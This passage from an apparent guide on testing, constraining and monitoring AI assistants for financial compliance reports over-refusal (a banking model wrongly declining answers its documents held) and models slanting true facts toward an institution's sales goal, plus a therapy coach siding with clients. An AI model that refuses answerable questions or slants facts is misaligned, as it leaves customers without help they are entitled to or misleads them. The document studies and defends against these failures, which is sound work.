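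Even the first row needs judgment. FINRA allows hypothetical illustrations of mathematical principles, so a reply showing how $10,000 would grow at an invented rate of 5 per cent might comply. The test writer has to decide which illustrations comply and write down the rule for whoever scores the replies.

Good test cases are hard to write, even on subjects much simpler than compliance. In *Humanity's First Exam*, Kelly, Kementsietsidis and colleagues (2026) gave AI models questions that most people can answer in a minute or two, such as how many mugs in a picture have no steam rising from them. They grouped the questions into families that test the same skill in slightly different ways. They threw out 115 of the 251 families that had passed a check with human volunteers, mostly because a question was ambiguous, a reference answer was wrong or a reworded version had changed the task. Compliance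 questions often have no single right answer, so a compliance team should expect to discard or rewrite many of its own test cases.

Each case needs several wordings. In the finished benchmark, every family has four questions, an original and three variants that change details such as the names or the order of clauses. When one of the 12 best models made mistakes in a family, it usually made them on only one of the four questions. In those cases, a firm that tested just one question, picked at random, would have had a three-in-four chance of missing the fault.

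The variants should include unusual questions that resemble common ones. In about 8 per cent of the wrong answers, the model solved the well-known version of a puzzle instead of the one it was given, or accepted a false premise. A brokerage's AI might similarly give its standard answer about retirement accounts to someone asking about an inherited account, which has different rules.

The tests also need ordinary questions that the AI should answer. An AI that refused everything would never make a misleading claim, but it would not give customers the support they need, which Britain's Consumer Duty requires of firms. Kelly and colleagues counted refusals as failures, which lowered Claude Opus 5.5's score for consistent success from 67.4 to 63.0 per cent, although it refused on only 1.6 per cent of tries.

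### Simulating customers

Some faults appear only after several messages. To find them, a tester can describe a customer and have a second AI play the part. A confused customer might mistake a fund's yield for guaranteed interest and never ask whether that is right. An insistent one might ask for a forecast, be refused, and then ask what the AI would do with its own money. To test how the AI treats vulnerable people, the simulated customer could mention a recent bereavement and, ten minutes later, ask about moving all their savings into one fund.

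The tester can also script the pressure word for word. *Knowledge After Collapse* (2026) contains scripted messages that push a language model to accept a false answer. The user flatly contradicts the model, claims to be certain, cites a trusted reference, or insists a second time, and each approach has several wordings. The questions are factual, but a compliance tester could borrow the pattern, for example by scripting a customer who says their accountant has confirmed that the fund can't lose money.

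A fixed script gives every version of the system the same messages, which makes results easier to compare, but it can't answer if the AI asks something like how soon the customer will need the money. A simulated customer played by an AI can answer, but it may give up too early or wander out of its role, and then a pass is weak evidence of compliance. A firm would probably want both kinds of test, and someone should read a few of the simulated conversations to check that the customers are behaving as intended.

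Longer conversations also give the AI more chances to fail. If each reply had a 0.5 per cent chance of breaking a rule, and the replies were independent, a ten-reply conversation would have about a 5 per cent chance of containing a violation. In practice the replies aren't independent, and the risk may change as the conversation goes on. Grow Therapy's coach tended to side with clients, and this depended partly on the earlier conversation, so single-question tests would probably have missed it.

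### Scoring the replies

Whoever scores the replies needs the written standard and the relevant facts for each case, such as the fund's fees and where its payments come from. People can score the replies, but a large set of tests will usually need an automated scorer, which also makes mistakes.

Kelly and colleagues used an AI judge to compare each response with a reference answer. A second AI re-examined the responses marked wrong and considered only 3 per cent of them possibly correct or defensible. It didn't check the responses that the judge had passed, and for a regulated firm, passing a bad reply is more dangerous than failing a good one. The firm should therefore have people rescore some of the passed conversations without knowing the first result.

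### One try or every try?

*Humanity's First Exam* is mainly meant to measure how often a model that can answer a question does so every time. Kelly and colleagues gave 18 models all 544 questions six times each and calculated two scores. The first is the share of individual tries that were right. The second is the average chance that a model would be right on all 16 tries if it answered each of the four questions in a family four times.

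| Model | Right on a single try | Right on all 16 tries |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-6.2 Astra | 97.8% | 92.4% |
| GPT-6.2 Sol | 97.3% | 86.9% |
| Gemini 4 Neon | 96.8% | 85.8% |
| GPT-6 Astra | 96.8% | 83.4% |
| Gemini 4 Carbon | 95.6% | 80.5% |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 91.2% | 63.0% |

The top five models got 96 to 98 per cent right on a single try, but averaged 86 per cent when every try had to be right. Claude Opus 5.5, which ranked 12th, was less than seven points behind the leader on the first measure but 29 points behind on the second.

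An example shows why the scores differ so much. Suppose a model answers three of the four questions in a family correctly on all six tries, and the fourth on five of the six. It has made one mistake in 24 tries, so its single-try score for the family is about 96 per cent. The stricter score for each question is the probability that four tries picked at random from the six are all correct. For the fourth question, only five of the 15 possible picks avoid the mistake, so it scores 33 per cent. The other three questions score 100 per cent. Multiplying the four scores together gives the family's score, which is also 33 per cent.

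On average, about half the points a model lost came from questions it got wrong on all six tries, and a single run is enough to find these faults. The other half came from questions it got wrong on only some tries. A firm that ran each test once would catch some of these faults and miss others.

A brokerage can't use these scores to estimate its AI's violation rate, because the benchmark tests models on easy questions rather than compliance. Kelly and colleagues asked each question on its own, without instructions from a firm, documents to consult or a long conversation. They also kept only questions that at least one model had already got wrong, so the failure rates are higher than they would be for easy questions in general.

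Mistakes about images made up 73 per cent of the wrong answers, but most customer conversations are text. On the families without images, the nine best models scored between 83 and 97 per cent on all 16 tries. The tests closest to a content rule are 13 families that check whether a model can follow strict instructions about format or about what not to do. They belong to a group of 40 families on maths and symbol manipulation, on which the same nine models scored 83 to 98 per cent. Following an instruction such as "don't use this word" is still much easier than deciding whether an answer about a fund leaves out something important.

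Each customer gets only one try at a question, so the single-try score on realistic conversations is the better guide to how many customers will receive a bad answer. Repeated tries show how reliable a single pass is. An AI that breaks a rule one time in 20 has a 95 per cent chance of passing one run and an 81 per cent chance of passing four in a row. As in a sampling audit, the firm would need 59 runs of the same case without a failure to be 95 per cent confident that the failure rate was below one in 20.

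Testing 500 cases in four wordings each, with 59 runs per wording, would take 118,000 conversations. A computer can generate them, but human reviewers would need nearly 20,000 hours to score them at ten minutes each. A sensible firm would run this many repetitions only for cases where a failure could cause someone to lose their savings or their health.

### Setting the threshold

As with a sampling audit, the firm should decide what counts as a pass before it sees the results. There is no agreed pass mark. In 2025 the FCA asked for views on AI Live Testing, a scheme to help firms test AI in live use. According to the FCA's *Summary of Feedback Received on the Engagement Paper proposing AI Live Testing* (2025), respondents asked whether 90 per cent accuracy would be enough or whether they would need 95 per cent. They also asked whether an AI needs to be as good as the people who do the job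 now, or significantly better. One firm reported that AI was expected to be nearly perfect, even where people couldn't reach the same standard.

A firm that demands perfect consistency from its AI may be asking for something its own staff have never shown. It can measure how well staff do by giving them the same tests. Four people answered the original question in each family for Kelly and colleagues. Their answers were right 91 per cent of the time, below the best models' single-try scores. But nobody answered the same question several times, so there is no human figure to compare with the models' scores on all 16 tries.

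As with sampling, the firm should be stricter about serious violations than about minor ones. An overall score can mislead because it depends on the mix of test questions. Suppose an AI mishandles 5 per cent of requests for forecasts and 0.1 per cent of other requests. If half the test questions ask for forecasts, it will fail about 2.6 per cent of the tests. If only 2 per cent of customers ask for forecasts, the violation rate after release will be about 0.2 per cent. During a market crash, when perhaps 30 per cent ask for them, the rate will rise to about 1.6 per cent. The firm should therefore report results for each kind of question, and weight any overall score by an estimate of how often customers ask each kind.

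### Model risk management

Banks already use model risk management to approve systems whose individual outputs nobody checks. It covers models such as those that estimate how many borrowers will default, where an error could lead to large losses. The current US guidance is *Revised Guidance on Model Risk Management* (SR 26-2), which the Federal Reserve and two other banking agencies issued in April 2026 to replace the 2011 guidance, SR 11-7.

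Under SR 26-2, a bank generally validates a model before first using it. Validators check whether the model's design, assumptions and data make sense, and compare its outputs with what happened. After release, the bank keeps monitoring the model in case products, customers or markets change. If the bank urgently needs to use a model before validation is complete, it should consider limiting the model's use or monitoring it more closely. Banks should also validate models they buy, even though the vendor may not share the code or data.

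SR 26-2 also calls for "effective challenge", meaning critical analysis by people with enough expertise to find problems, enough independence to be objective, and enough standing in the bank to get the model changed. For an AI assistant, this could come from a team that doesn't report to the head of sales. The team would write its own test cases, try to provoke violations that the developers hadn't thought of, and have the power to delay the release if it found a serious fault.

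However, SR 26-2 excludes generative and agentic AI in a footnote because they are "novel and rapidly evolving", and leaves banks to decide on controls through their general risk management. The guidance is also aimed mainly at banks with more than $30 billion in assets, and supervisors won't criticise a bank merely for departing from it, although they can still act against unsafe practices. A brokerage or insurer may therefore find its principles useful for a chatbot, but applying them does not meet a regulatory standard.

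The three agencies may fill this gap. One of them, the OCC (2026), wrote that the agencies planned to ask for information on banks' use of AI, including generative AI, "in the near future". In July, *Model Risk Management Guidance SR 26-2 in the Era of AI*, an article by the consultancy CRA (2026), still described this request as planned.

The comparison with real outcomes is the hardest part of the discipline to transfer. If a bank's model predicts that 2 per cent of borrowers will default, the bank can wait and count the defaults. A brokerage can't count misleading replies this way, because the customer may never notice, and a loss on the fund wouldn't prove that the reply was misleading. Somebody has to read the conversation and judge it, so outcomes analysis for an AI assistant becomes largely an audit of sampled conversations, subject to reviewers' errors.

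### Testing again after a change

A pass applies only to the version tested, which may soon be replaced. Kelly and colleagues used Gemini 3.5 Flash while choosing their questions. Before they could run the main evaluation, Google withdrew the model and redirected requests to the newer Gemini 3.6 Flash. A firm that relied on the older model could have ended up serving customers with one it had never tested.

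Newer or more expensive models aren't always more reliable. Google's flagship, Gemini 4 Carbon, did worse on *Humanity's First Exam* than the mid-range Gemini 4 Neon, though the margin of error on each score was about six percentage points.

Changing a single setting can make a bigger difference than changing the model. When Kelly and colleagues had Gemini 4 Carbon reason less before answering, its score on all 16 tries fell from 80.5 to 63.1 per cent, and from 97.5 to 55.1 per cent in the group that includes following strict instructions. A firm might well make that change to cut costs or shorten the customer's wait, without thinking of the result as a new system.

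When a firm updates the documents its AI reads, it also has to update the expected answers in its tests. If a fund raises its fee from 0.4 to 0.6 per cent and the tests still expect 0.4, the scorer will fail correct replies and pass any that quote the old fee.

Rerunning every test is the safest response to a new model. For a small change to one document, a firm could run the tests on that subject and a random selection of the rest, in case the change affected something unexpected. It could also run a few dozen tests every day to detect unannounced updates. Respondents to the FCA complained that vendors continuously update large models and that customers can't see when this happens.

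Repeated testing becomes less informative as developers learn the questions. If they adjust the AI's instructions until it passes 500 known cases, the result shows that it can handle those cases, but is much weaker evidence that it can handle new ones. Kelly and colleagues kept all but 112 of their 544 questions private. A firm's independent team could likewise hold back some of its tests and replace any questions that the developers have seen.

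### Testing with real customers

Simulated customers can raise only the problems that their writers think of or the AI playing them generates. Real customers misspell the name of a fund, ask three questions at once, or leave and come back the next day. Some are too embarrassed to mention their debts. Respondents to the FCA warned more generally that a model can behave very differently in use than in tests, and that unlikely but very harmful events are difficult to test for. These warnings are opinions, not measurements, and 52 of the 67 respondents weren't regulated firms. Those 52 included AI specialists and consultancies, some of which may sell testing.

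Firms can make the simulations more realistic by basing them on complaints and transcripts of calls with human staff. They can then release the AI to a small group of customers and have reviewers grade those conversations by the same standard as the simulated ones. If real customers who ask about forecasts get bad answers five times as often as simulated customers, the simulation is too easy and the firm should fix it before relying on it again.

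The FCA's AI Live Testing supports trials of this kind. The FCA and its technical partner Advai, a London company that tests AI systems, help firms with risk management and live monitoring. Work with the first group, which included NatWest, Monzo and Santander, was due to start in October 2025. Their projects included tools to help customers resolve debts and make spending and saving decisions. Eight firms in a second group, including Barclays and UBS, began testing in April 2026 (FCA, 2026). Some of their systems are for customers, such as one that gives support with investments, and others do internal work such as detecting money laundering.

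Live Testing also supplied some of the examples in the FCA's *AI in financial services* (2026), its October paper on how firms use AI. According to LawFuel's *FCA Issues Guidance for Firms on Their Use of AI* (2026), which reproduces a law firm's summary, the examples cover vulnerable customers and the Consumer Duty, governance and accountability, and operational resilience. The FCA doesn't plan extra rules for AI, so firms still have to work out what test result would satisfy the existing ones.

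The second group's testing runs until the end of 2026, and the FCA expects to publish an evaluation in the first quarter of 2027. The FCA chose the firms from those that applied, so they are probably better prepared than most. The evaluation would be most useful if it reported how each system scored in tests before release and how often it then made mistakes with customers.

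## How far can an AI's answers be limited to approved content?

Testing can only show how an AI replied to the questions in the test. A firm can make unexpected answers less likely by limiting what the AI can say. Under the strictest limits, the AI only picks from answers that a principal has already approved. Under the loosest, the AI writes freely and the firm relies on the instructions it has given the AI.

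Suppose a customer who will retire in three years asks a brokerage's assistant whether its income fund is a safe place for their savings. For an invented fund, the reply might look like this:

| How the firm limits the AI | What the customer might read |
|---|---|
| It picks from approved answers | The income fund invests in shares and bonds. Its value can fall, and you may get back less than you put in. |
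| It fills gaps in approved templates | The income fund yields 5.1 per cent a year. In its worst year, its value fell by 18 per cent. |
| It can use only permitted phrases | Risk level: medium. Minimum holding period: five years. Next step: speak to an adviser. |
| It writes from approved documents | The factsheet recommends holding the fund for at least five years, so it may not suit money you need in three. (Factsheet, page 2) |
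| It follows instructions | With three years to go, I'd be careful. The fund has been steady, but a fall just before you retire would hurt. |

Only the last two replies take account of the three years, which the customer most needs to hear about. But nobody at the firm has read either reply, and the claim that the fund "has been steady" is hard to reconcile with a fall of 18 per cent.

### Picking from approved answers

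A firm can write a set of answers and have the AI match each question to one of them and display that answer word for word. This is the closest a live conversation comes to ordinary advance approval. If a brokerage stores 400 answers, a principal reads each one once before the AI uses it.

Limiting an AI to approved answers guarantees that the wording is approved, but the AI can still choose an answer that doesn't fit the question. Suppose a customer asks about a fund, "Can I get my money out without losing any?" and the AI picks the answer about fees, which begins, "You can withdraw at any time without charge." The answer is true, but the customer could take it to mean that the fund can't lose money. If the AI chose the wrong answer in 2 per cent of one million conversations, 20,000 customers would get an approved answer that didn't address their question.

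When no stored answer closely matches a question, the firm can have the AI say that it doesn't know. Requiring a closer match prevents more bad matches, but it also turns away more people whose questions do have a stored answer.

Customers may also get less help from prepared answers. The FCA's *Money talks* (2025) describes a randomised trial in which 9,305 UK adults chose a savings account for an imaginary saver. One group read a web page of questions and answers written by people. Another group had only a chatbot, with replies written by an AI and reviewed beforehand by FCA staff. This group couldn't type questions and instead chose from three follow-up questions. In the web-page group, 49 per cent picked the right account. The chatbot group's rate was 12 percentage points lower.

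About a quarter of the chatbot group never opened it and so saw no guidance, which probably explains part of the gap. But even among those who asked at least one follow-up question, only 40 per cent chose correctly. *Money Talks* (Ahmed, Almond and colleagues, 2025), a summary of the trial, suggests that people may have used the chatbot so little because they couldn't type their own questions. The chatbot and web-page groups also read different texts, so the trial can't show how much of the gap came from the restriction. A third group, which had both the web page and a chatbot, did about as well as the web-page group. A firm with a tightly limited assistant should therefore probably keep its ordinary guidance available alongside it.

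In the EU, limiting a chatbot to fixed answers can affect which laws apply. *Reaching the last mile?* (2026), which examines patient-support chatbots, explains that a chatbot running purely on if-then rules or decision trees doesn't count as AI under the EU's AI Act. A language model that picks from stored answers probably wouldn't be exempt, because it doesn't use fixed rules to choose. Medical device rules depend instead on whether the chatbot has a medical purpose, so a drug company can't avoid them by limiting its chatbot to approved text.

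### Filling gaps in templates

A template is an approved sentence with gaps, such as "The income fund yields [yield] a year." The AI picks the template, and ordinary software fills the gap from the firm's database. FINRA's filing rules already allow for such templates.

The Hong Kong Monetary Authority (HKMA), the city's banking regulator, runs a programme in which banks test generative AI. According to HKMA's *Responsible Innovation with GenA.I. in the Banking Industry* (2025), one bank found that product names and similar details in its training data were making its model less accurate. It trained the model to write placeholders instead, which lets the bank insert the real names and values from a live database. This keeps the model from writing those details itself, but it still writes the sentences around them, so the limit is looser than an approved template.

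With a full template, the firm knows the wording and where the figures come from, but some figures can make the wording misleading. "You'll pay only [fee] a year" might be fair for a fee of 0.2 per cent and misleading for one of 1.9 per cent, so the approver has to consider the whole range of values. A template with three gaps and ten possible values for each can produce 1,000 texts. An approver won't read them all, but could check the highest and lowest values and any combination that changes the meaning.

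### Restricting the model's words

A language model writes one token (a word or part of a word) at a time. At each step, it assigns a probability to every possible token. In restricted decoding, software rules out any token that would break the firm's grammar, a set of rules for what a valid reply looks like. The model then picks from the remaining tokens.

Suppose the grammar allows only "low-risk", "medium-risk" or "high-risk" after "This fund is", and that each is a single token, for simplicity. The model gives them probabilities of 3, 2 and 1 per cent. The other 94 per cent goes to endings the grammar forbids, such as "unsuitable for you". The software discards those and rescales the remaining three to add up to 100 per cent, giving 50, 33 and 17 per cent. The most likely reply is now "This fund is low-risk", which originally had a probability of only 3 per cent and may well be false.

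Restricted decoding therefore guarantees the form of a reply but not its meaning, and many valid replies can still be wrong. In *Stay Within Your Bounds* (2026), a small language model wrote database queries under a grammar. Every query was valid, but only 26.0 per cent gave the right result. Letting the model compare four candidate sequences instead of following one raised this to 50.9 per cent, and every query was still valid. A larger model would probably do better, but the grammar can't supply knowledge that the model lacks.

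*GrammarRL* (2026) reports the same weakness, which is worst when the answer the model would otherwise give fits the grammar poorly. Training the model to work within the grammar raised scores by an average of 9.8 points over the simplest form of restricted decoding.

Even the guarantee about form has gaps. *Accelerating Constrained Decoding with Token Space Compression* (2026) points out that the software only ensures that the text so far could be the beginning of a valid reply. A reply stops when it reaches its length limit, so a grammar that requires a risk warning in the last sentence could still produce replies without one. The software may also contain bugs. *Machine-Checked Grammar-Constrained Decoding* (2026) notes that researchers have found them in carefully engineered systems, and provides a computer-checked proof that the core of one algorithm is correct under stated assumptions.

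A list of banned words is a simpler restriction, but it can block accurate statements as well as misleading ones. Banning "guaranteed" would stop the AI from promising guaranteed returns and also from telling a customer that returns are not guaranteed.

Restricted decoding can make customers wait longer for answers, depending on the software. On a set of maths problems in *When Correct Isn't Usable* (2026), it took 3.6 to 8.2 times as long as ordinary generation, and better-written instructions gave more accurate output. *Accelerating Constrained Decoding with Token Space Compression* found that, with one complicated grammar, a leading program hadn't finished its test after 24 hours. The same paper introduces a method with almost no delay, but it needs some preparation for each grammar, which a firm would have to repeat when it changed the rules. *Efficient Grammar-Constrained Decoding via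 Parser Stack Classification* (2026) also reports speeds close to those of ordinary generation.

### Writing from approved documents

Many firms let the AI write its own sentences but give it approved documents to work from. Engineers call this retrieval-augmented generation. Software splits the documents into short passages and finds those closest in meaning to the customer's question. The model then writes an answer from these passages and, in many systems, cites them. One Hong Kong bank instructed its model to begin each reply with the source's title and gave users a button that shows the exact paragraph.

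A citation makes an answer easier to check, but the answer can still be wrong. *SoK* (2026), a review of these systems, lists several causes. The passages may be on the right subject without containing the answer, they may contradict each other, or the model may miss information in the middle of a long text. If the brokerage leaves last year's factsheet in the collection, its assistant could quote an old fee and cite a genuine document.

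Measured error rates vary widely. In *Not Wrong, But Untrue* (2025), researchers asked three AI tools questions about a supplied set of documents, and 12 of the 40 replies contained something the documents didn't support. The rate was 40 per cent for both ChatGPT and Gemini, and 13 per cent for NotebookLM, which is built around citations. NotebookLM's figure is based on two of 15 replies, so its true rate could be anywhere from about 2 to 40 per cent. *SoK* cites earlier research that found error rates of up to 33 per cent in legal research tools.

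The choice of model greatly affects how often answers contain unsupported or contradictory statements. *Evidence Graph Consistency in Retrieval-Augmented Generation* (2026) uses a collection of 5,767 answers from older models, in which people marked every such statement. They found at least one in 4.4 per cent of GPT-4's answers and 51.2 per cent of those from the much smaller Llama-2-7B. Today's best models probably make fewer of these errors than any of these models did, so a firm needs to measure its own system.

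Omissions and marketing-like tone may matter more for compliance than invented facts. *You don't need a university degree to comprehend data protection this way* (2025) tested a chatbot that answered questions about companies' privacy policies and found problems in 60 of 368 replies. Of those, five contained invented content, 12 left out relevant information, and another 12 copied the policies' reassuring, marketing-like tone. If a brokerage gives its AI sales brochures to work from, the answers will probably sound promotional too.

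*FinRAG-12B* (Katerenchuk, Duboue and colleagues, 2026) describes a model used at more than 40 financial institutions to answer bank customers' questions from documents. Most of the researchers worked for the companies that sell the model. To train it to say "I don't know" when the documents didn't contain the answer, they included many unanswerable questions in its training data. On a test of 258 banking questions, it declined to answer 12.0 per cent. The model they had started from declined 4.3 per cent, which they considered unsafe, and GPT-4.1 declined 20.2 per cent, which they considered excessive.

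A refusal rate alone doesn't show whether the refusals were right. Katerenchuk and colleagues report that one version of the model declined 13.2 per cent of the questions, and that only 56 per cent of those refusals were correct. That is about 15 wrongful refusals in 258 questions, or 6 per cent. At that rate, one million conversations with one question each would leave nearly 60,000 people without an answer that the firm's documents contained.

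Training could just as easily produce a model with too little caution. A version trained only on outside data declined a single question in the test, which it should have answered. When the developers mixed all their training data instead of using it in stages, the model declined 46.5 per cent of questions.

The model's results also show that citing a source doesn't guarantee a good answer. On a public test of 150 questions about company filings, the model cited a source in 97.3 per cent of its answers, but the answers themselves scored only 0.284 out of 1. The two models it was compared with scored lower.

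Customers at a large US credit union got 84.5 per cent of their queries resolved with the new model and 77.4 per cent with the old one. Both models used the same documents, and the comparison covered 3,297 queries from May to December 2025. But resolving a query doesn't necessarily mean the answer was compliant, since a customer may be satisfied with a confident wrong answer. Katerenchuk and colleagues also warn that their tests may not carry over to investment advice or insurance.

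The HKMA's headline results have a similar gap. They cover the time banks saved and how users rated the output, but not how often a chatbot misinformed a customer. HSBC (2025), one of the participating banks, tested its chatbot on simulated customer interactions, so its trial couldn't have measured how often real customers were misinformed.

Delay seems to be a minor problem for these systems. The HKMA warns that searching the documents makes customers wait longer, but the banking model took about 0.57 seconds on average to write a complete answer.

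In health care, *Reaching the last mile?* describes having a language model draw on a pre-approved collection as a way to combine flexibility with control, and notes that the model may paraphrase what it finds. A drug company could turn paraphrasing off and show patients the approved passage word for word. This would be close to using a set of approved answers, but the system could still show a patient the wrong one.

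### Relying on instructions

The loosest option is to write the firm's policy into the AI's instructions, or to train the model on example replies that follow the policy. Under an instruction quoted by the HKMA, a bank's assistant must use only the product information supplied and, if the answer isn't there, apologise in set words and give a phone number. A well-behaved model will usually comply, but nothing prevents it from writing something else.

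The HKMA calls careful instructions "a mitigation, not a guarantee". Banks in its programme found that small changes in wording could change the output significantly, and that instructions alone didn't produce consistently good results. *PolicyGuard* (2026) takes the same view of AI agents that book flights and change orders, and proposes a separate program to check each action. One Hong Kong bank also adjusted its model to favour the most probable words. This makes replies more predictable, but if the most probable reply is wrong, more customers will receive it.

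Instructions work fairly well until several apply at once. In *Beyond Single-Policy*, Liu, Hu and colleagues (2026) invented 30 companies with 882 rules in total and wrote 900 customer requests that each involved at least two rules. For example, a customer might ask about a food product and about their diabetes in the same message. If the company allows product descriptions but forbids personal medical advice, the chatbot should answer the first part and decline the second.

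Liu and colleagues found that five models mishandled 2 to 4 per cent of requests when tested on one rule at a time, but 16 to 49 per cent when the same rules applied together. The nine models in the main test mishandled an average of 33.1 per cent. Most failures involved only one of two errors, either giving forbidden content or withholding content that the customer was entitled to.

Most models had the most trouble with rules that require a step before answering. For example, a brokerage firm might want its assistant to discuss a fund only after asking when the customer will need the money.

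These rates don't predict how often ordinary customers will get a bad reply, because Liu and colleagues designed the requests to expose failures, another AI graded the replies, and newer models have since come out. But requests often involve several rules. In 1,000 real chatbot cases labelled by people, 47.6 per cent involved more than one. The retirement question is a typical example, because the assistant can describe the fund but may not be allowed to recommend it.

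Liu and colleagues also wrote 30 such requests for each of three chatbots that city governments were already using. The chatbots got 44 of the 90 wrong.

### How approved parts can mislead

It might seem that an AI which uses only approved sentences can't break the rules. But whether an answer misleads depends on the whole answer. Suppose a principal has approved these four sentences about the income fund:

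- It has paid out every month for ten years.
- You can withdraw at any time without a fee.
- Some of the payments returned investors' own capital.
- In its worst year, its value fell by 18 per cent.

If the AI gives the retiring customer only the sentences about monthly payments and free withdrawals, the answer is true but badly misleading. Adding the other two sentences would help, but not much if they come after several paragraphs of good news and the customer stops reading before reaching them.

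The number of possible answers grows much faster than the number of approved sentences. An AI that can combine any three of 20 approved sentences, in any order, can produce 20 × 19 × 18 = 6,840 different answers. The principal approved each sentence but may not have seen any of these combinations.

*RCMN* (2026), a classification of misleading messages, defines a message as misleading to the extent that it encourages a different interpretation from the one the evidence supports, whether or not its individual statements are true. FINRA's ban on omitting material facts is based on much the same idea.

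Language models slant true facts when doing so serves a goal they have been given. *JANUS* (Giannouris, Kabir and Ananiadou, 2026) tested 12 models on 160 invented scenarios, 20 of them about finance. Each scenario came with three facts in favour of a decision and three against. Every model wrote a neutral summary and another on behalf of an institution with a goal, such as encouraging people to invest. The instructions stated the goal but didn't tell the model to mislead anyone.

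The models left out very little in pursuit of the goal. The largest shift in the balance of facts was about one fact in every 11 scenarios. But all 12 models moved favourable facts nearer the start on average and worded the facts in ways that suited the institution. With DeepSeek v4 in its reasoning mode, a favourable fact came before an unfavourable one about 17 percentage points more often than in the neutral summary. A model can also keep a figure but change its effect, for example by describing a maximum cost of $8,900 as "just $8,900".

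A check for missing facts would have detected almost none of this. The scores describe the summaries and don't show whether readers would have made worse decisions. A firm can still act on the result with little effort by keeping sales goals out of its AI's instructions.

Software that handles approved text can also produce answers that don't address the question. *Detecting and Repairing Hallucinations in Retrieval-Augmented Generation* (2026) gives the example of a program that tried to fix an unsupported claim about ambience by replacing it with a genuine source sentence about the menu.

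The HKMA suggests a way to avoid bias that carries a similar risk, though it doesn't identify the risk. Software could intercept a question about whether a product suits "an elderly retiree" and ask the AI instead about someone with a low tolerance for risk and a fixed income. The rewording still relies on assumptions about retired people, and it removes the customer's age, which affects how long their savings have to last. The AI could answer the new question correctly and still mislead the customer.

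The best protection is to approve complete answers instead of separate sentences. If that is too restrictive, the firm can tie certain sentences together, so that the software never shows the sentence about monthly payments without the one about returned capital. This is only a rule about form, but someone who understands the fund chose it to protect the meaning. Neither method covers everything, because a customer who asks five questions will read five approved answers in an order that nobody planned.

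### Adding fixed risk warnings

A firm can use ordinary software to insert the approved text of a risk warning, so that the model can't shorten, reword or omit it. This works with any of the methods above.

The firm still has to decide when the warning appears. If it follows every reply, including those about opening hours, customers may learn to skip it. If it appears only in conversations about investments, the software has to recognise them and will miss some. A customer who asks where to "park" money for a few years may never use the word "invest".

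A warning can also come too late. If it appears under a long reply, the customer may buy before seeing it. On a phone call, they may interrupt or hang up before hearing it. The software can often identify the topic from the question, so it could show the warning before the model starts writing. The firm should then check that customers can see the whole warning on a small screen.

A standard warning does little to correct a specific false impression. If the assistant has called the income fund steady, the customer can read that investments can go down as well as up and still not know that the fund lost 18 per cent in a year.

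### Handing a topic to a person

For some subjects, the safest approved answer is an offer to connect the user with a person. A brokerage might do this for questions about whether a fund suits a particular customer, and a drug company for questions about pregnancy. The retirement question would then go to an adviser, whichever method the firm used for its other answers.

Banks in the HKMA's programme defined in advance which questions were out of scope. The HKMA also suggests having the model attach a confidence level to its facts and sending low-confidence replies to people for review. This review doesn't catch errors in high-confidence replies.

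Recognising when to hand over is hard for a model that relies on instructions. GPT-5.5 had the lowest overall error rate of the nine models Liu and colleagues tested, but it mishandled 22 per cent of the requests it should have sent elsewhere, its worst result in any category. A separate program that looks only for restricted topics might do better, though customers don't always name the topic. A customer who writes that they haven't slept since moving their pension could be complaining, asking for advice or showing signs of distress.

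Handovers also need staff. If the brokerage passed on 5 per cent of one million monthly conversations and each handover took ten minutes, it would need about 52 full-time employees. Some customers would give up while they waited. The rest would hear an unscripted answer from a person, which can also be wrong, as the Medicare sales calls showed.

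## Can automated monitors check every conversation?

An automated monitor is a program, separate from the AI that talks to customers, that reads conversations and flags or blocks suspected violations. A monitor could read all of a brokerage's one million monthly conversations, which would take people about 167,000 hours. But it will miss some violations and flag some compliant replies, and when violations are rare, most of its flags will be wrong.

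### Keywords, classifiers and language models

The simplest monitors search for words or patterns, such as "guaranteed" within five words of "return". The firm can see exactly why a keyword rule flagged a conversation, and the same text always gets the same result. But a rule like this can flag accurate statements, and it would miss an implied guarantee such as "this fund has never let anyone down". Keyword rules can check that a standard risk warning is there, but not whether the customer needed to hear about some other risk.

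Keyword matching can differ substantially from expert judgment. *ClinicalBench* (2026), a test of AI answers about patients' hospital records, reports that a keyword scorer and a physician agreed on only 54.2 per cent of 240 answers, with a kappa of 0.18, where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect agreement. The scorer was usually too strict. But for one version of the AI, it passed every answer to a group of questions about changes, while the physician fully accepted none. The answers named the right medicines, which was all the scorer looked for, but didn't compare them correctly. Faulty reference answers caused many of the disagreements, but agreement was only 64.2 per cent even where the reference answer was right.

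A classifier is a model trained on examples labelled compliant or noncompliant. It scores each new reply, and the firm flags replies that score above a threshold it chooses. A classifier can learn that "never let anyone down" is a promise even though the phrase contains no banned word. But it needs many examples, and usually more training when the rules change.

The third option is to give a general language model the rules and the conversation and ask whether the AI broke any of them. *Who judges the judges?* (2026) gives an example with four yes-or-no questions. A customer asks for the key points of a bank's annual report, and the AI's summary includes the bank's forecast of 4 to 6 per cent growth. The summary passes two questions because it doesn't pose as the work of a human expert and isn't personal advice that needs a referral to a professional. It fails the other two because it mentions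 no uncertainty and presents the forecast as confidently as the audited figures. A compliance officer can change such a monitor by editing a question, but the model may not interpret the question as the officer intended.

### Before the reply or after the conversation

A firm can run a monitor that checks each AI reply before it reaches the customer. The monitor reads the reply along with the conversation so far. Software then sends the reply, has the AI write another, or shows an approved message instead. This automates message-by-message review, but FINRA's Rule 2210 calls for approval by a registered principal, and a program can't be one.

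Advertising platforms already review material automatically on a large scale. By the end of 2025, Google's systems were checking most new responsive search ads as soon as advertisers submitted them, according to PPC Land's *Google's 2025 Ads Safety Report*. Google assembles these ads from headlines and descriptions that advertisers supply.

Checking each reply before the customer sees it makes the customer wait, especially if the assistant would otherwise show its words as it writes them. Checking one sentence at a time could shorten the wait, but the monitor would then have to assess "the fund has paid out every month for ten years" before processing the next sentence, which might explain that some payments returned investors' own capital.

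Blocking also means that false alarms disrupt customers' conversations. If a monitor wrongly blocks 1 per cent of compliant replies, and its errors are independent, it will interrupt nearly 10 per cent of compliant ten-reply conversations. A firm might therefore block only the replies that the monitor scores as most likely to be violations, and have people review the less certain ones later.

A monitor that runs after the conversation can read all of it. It can detect that a customer wrote "so I can't lose money, then" and that the AI moved on without correcting them. The firm can also rerun it on old transcripts after discovering a new kind of fault. But the customer may have bought the fund before the monitor flags the problem, so the firm can only correct the mistake or compensate them. Many firms will want monitors both during and after conversations, because each catches violations that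 the other can't.

### Why most flags are wrong

Suppose 1,000 of the brokerage's one million conversations contain violations. Its monitor has a sensitivity of 90 per cent, so it flags 900 of them and misses 100. Its specificity is 99 per cent, so it wrongly flags 1 per cent of the 999,000 compliant conversations, or 9,990. Only about 8 per cent of the 10,890 flagged conversations contain violations.

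The same monitor would look much better if violations were more common:

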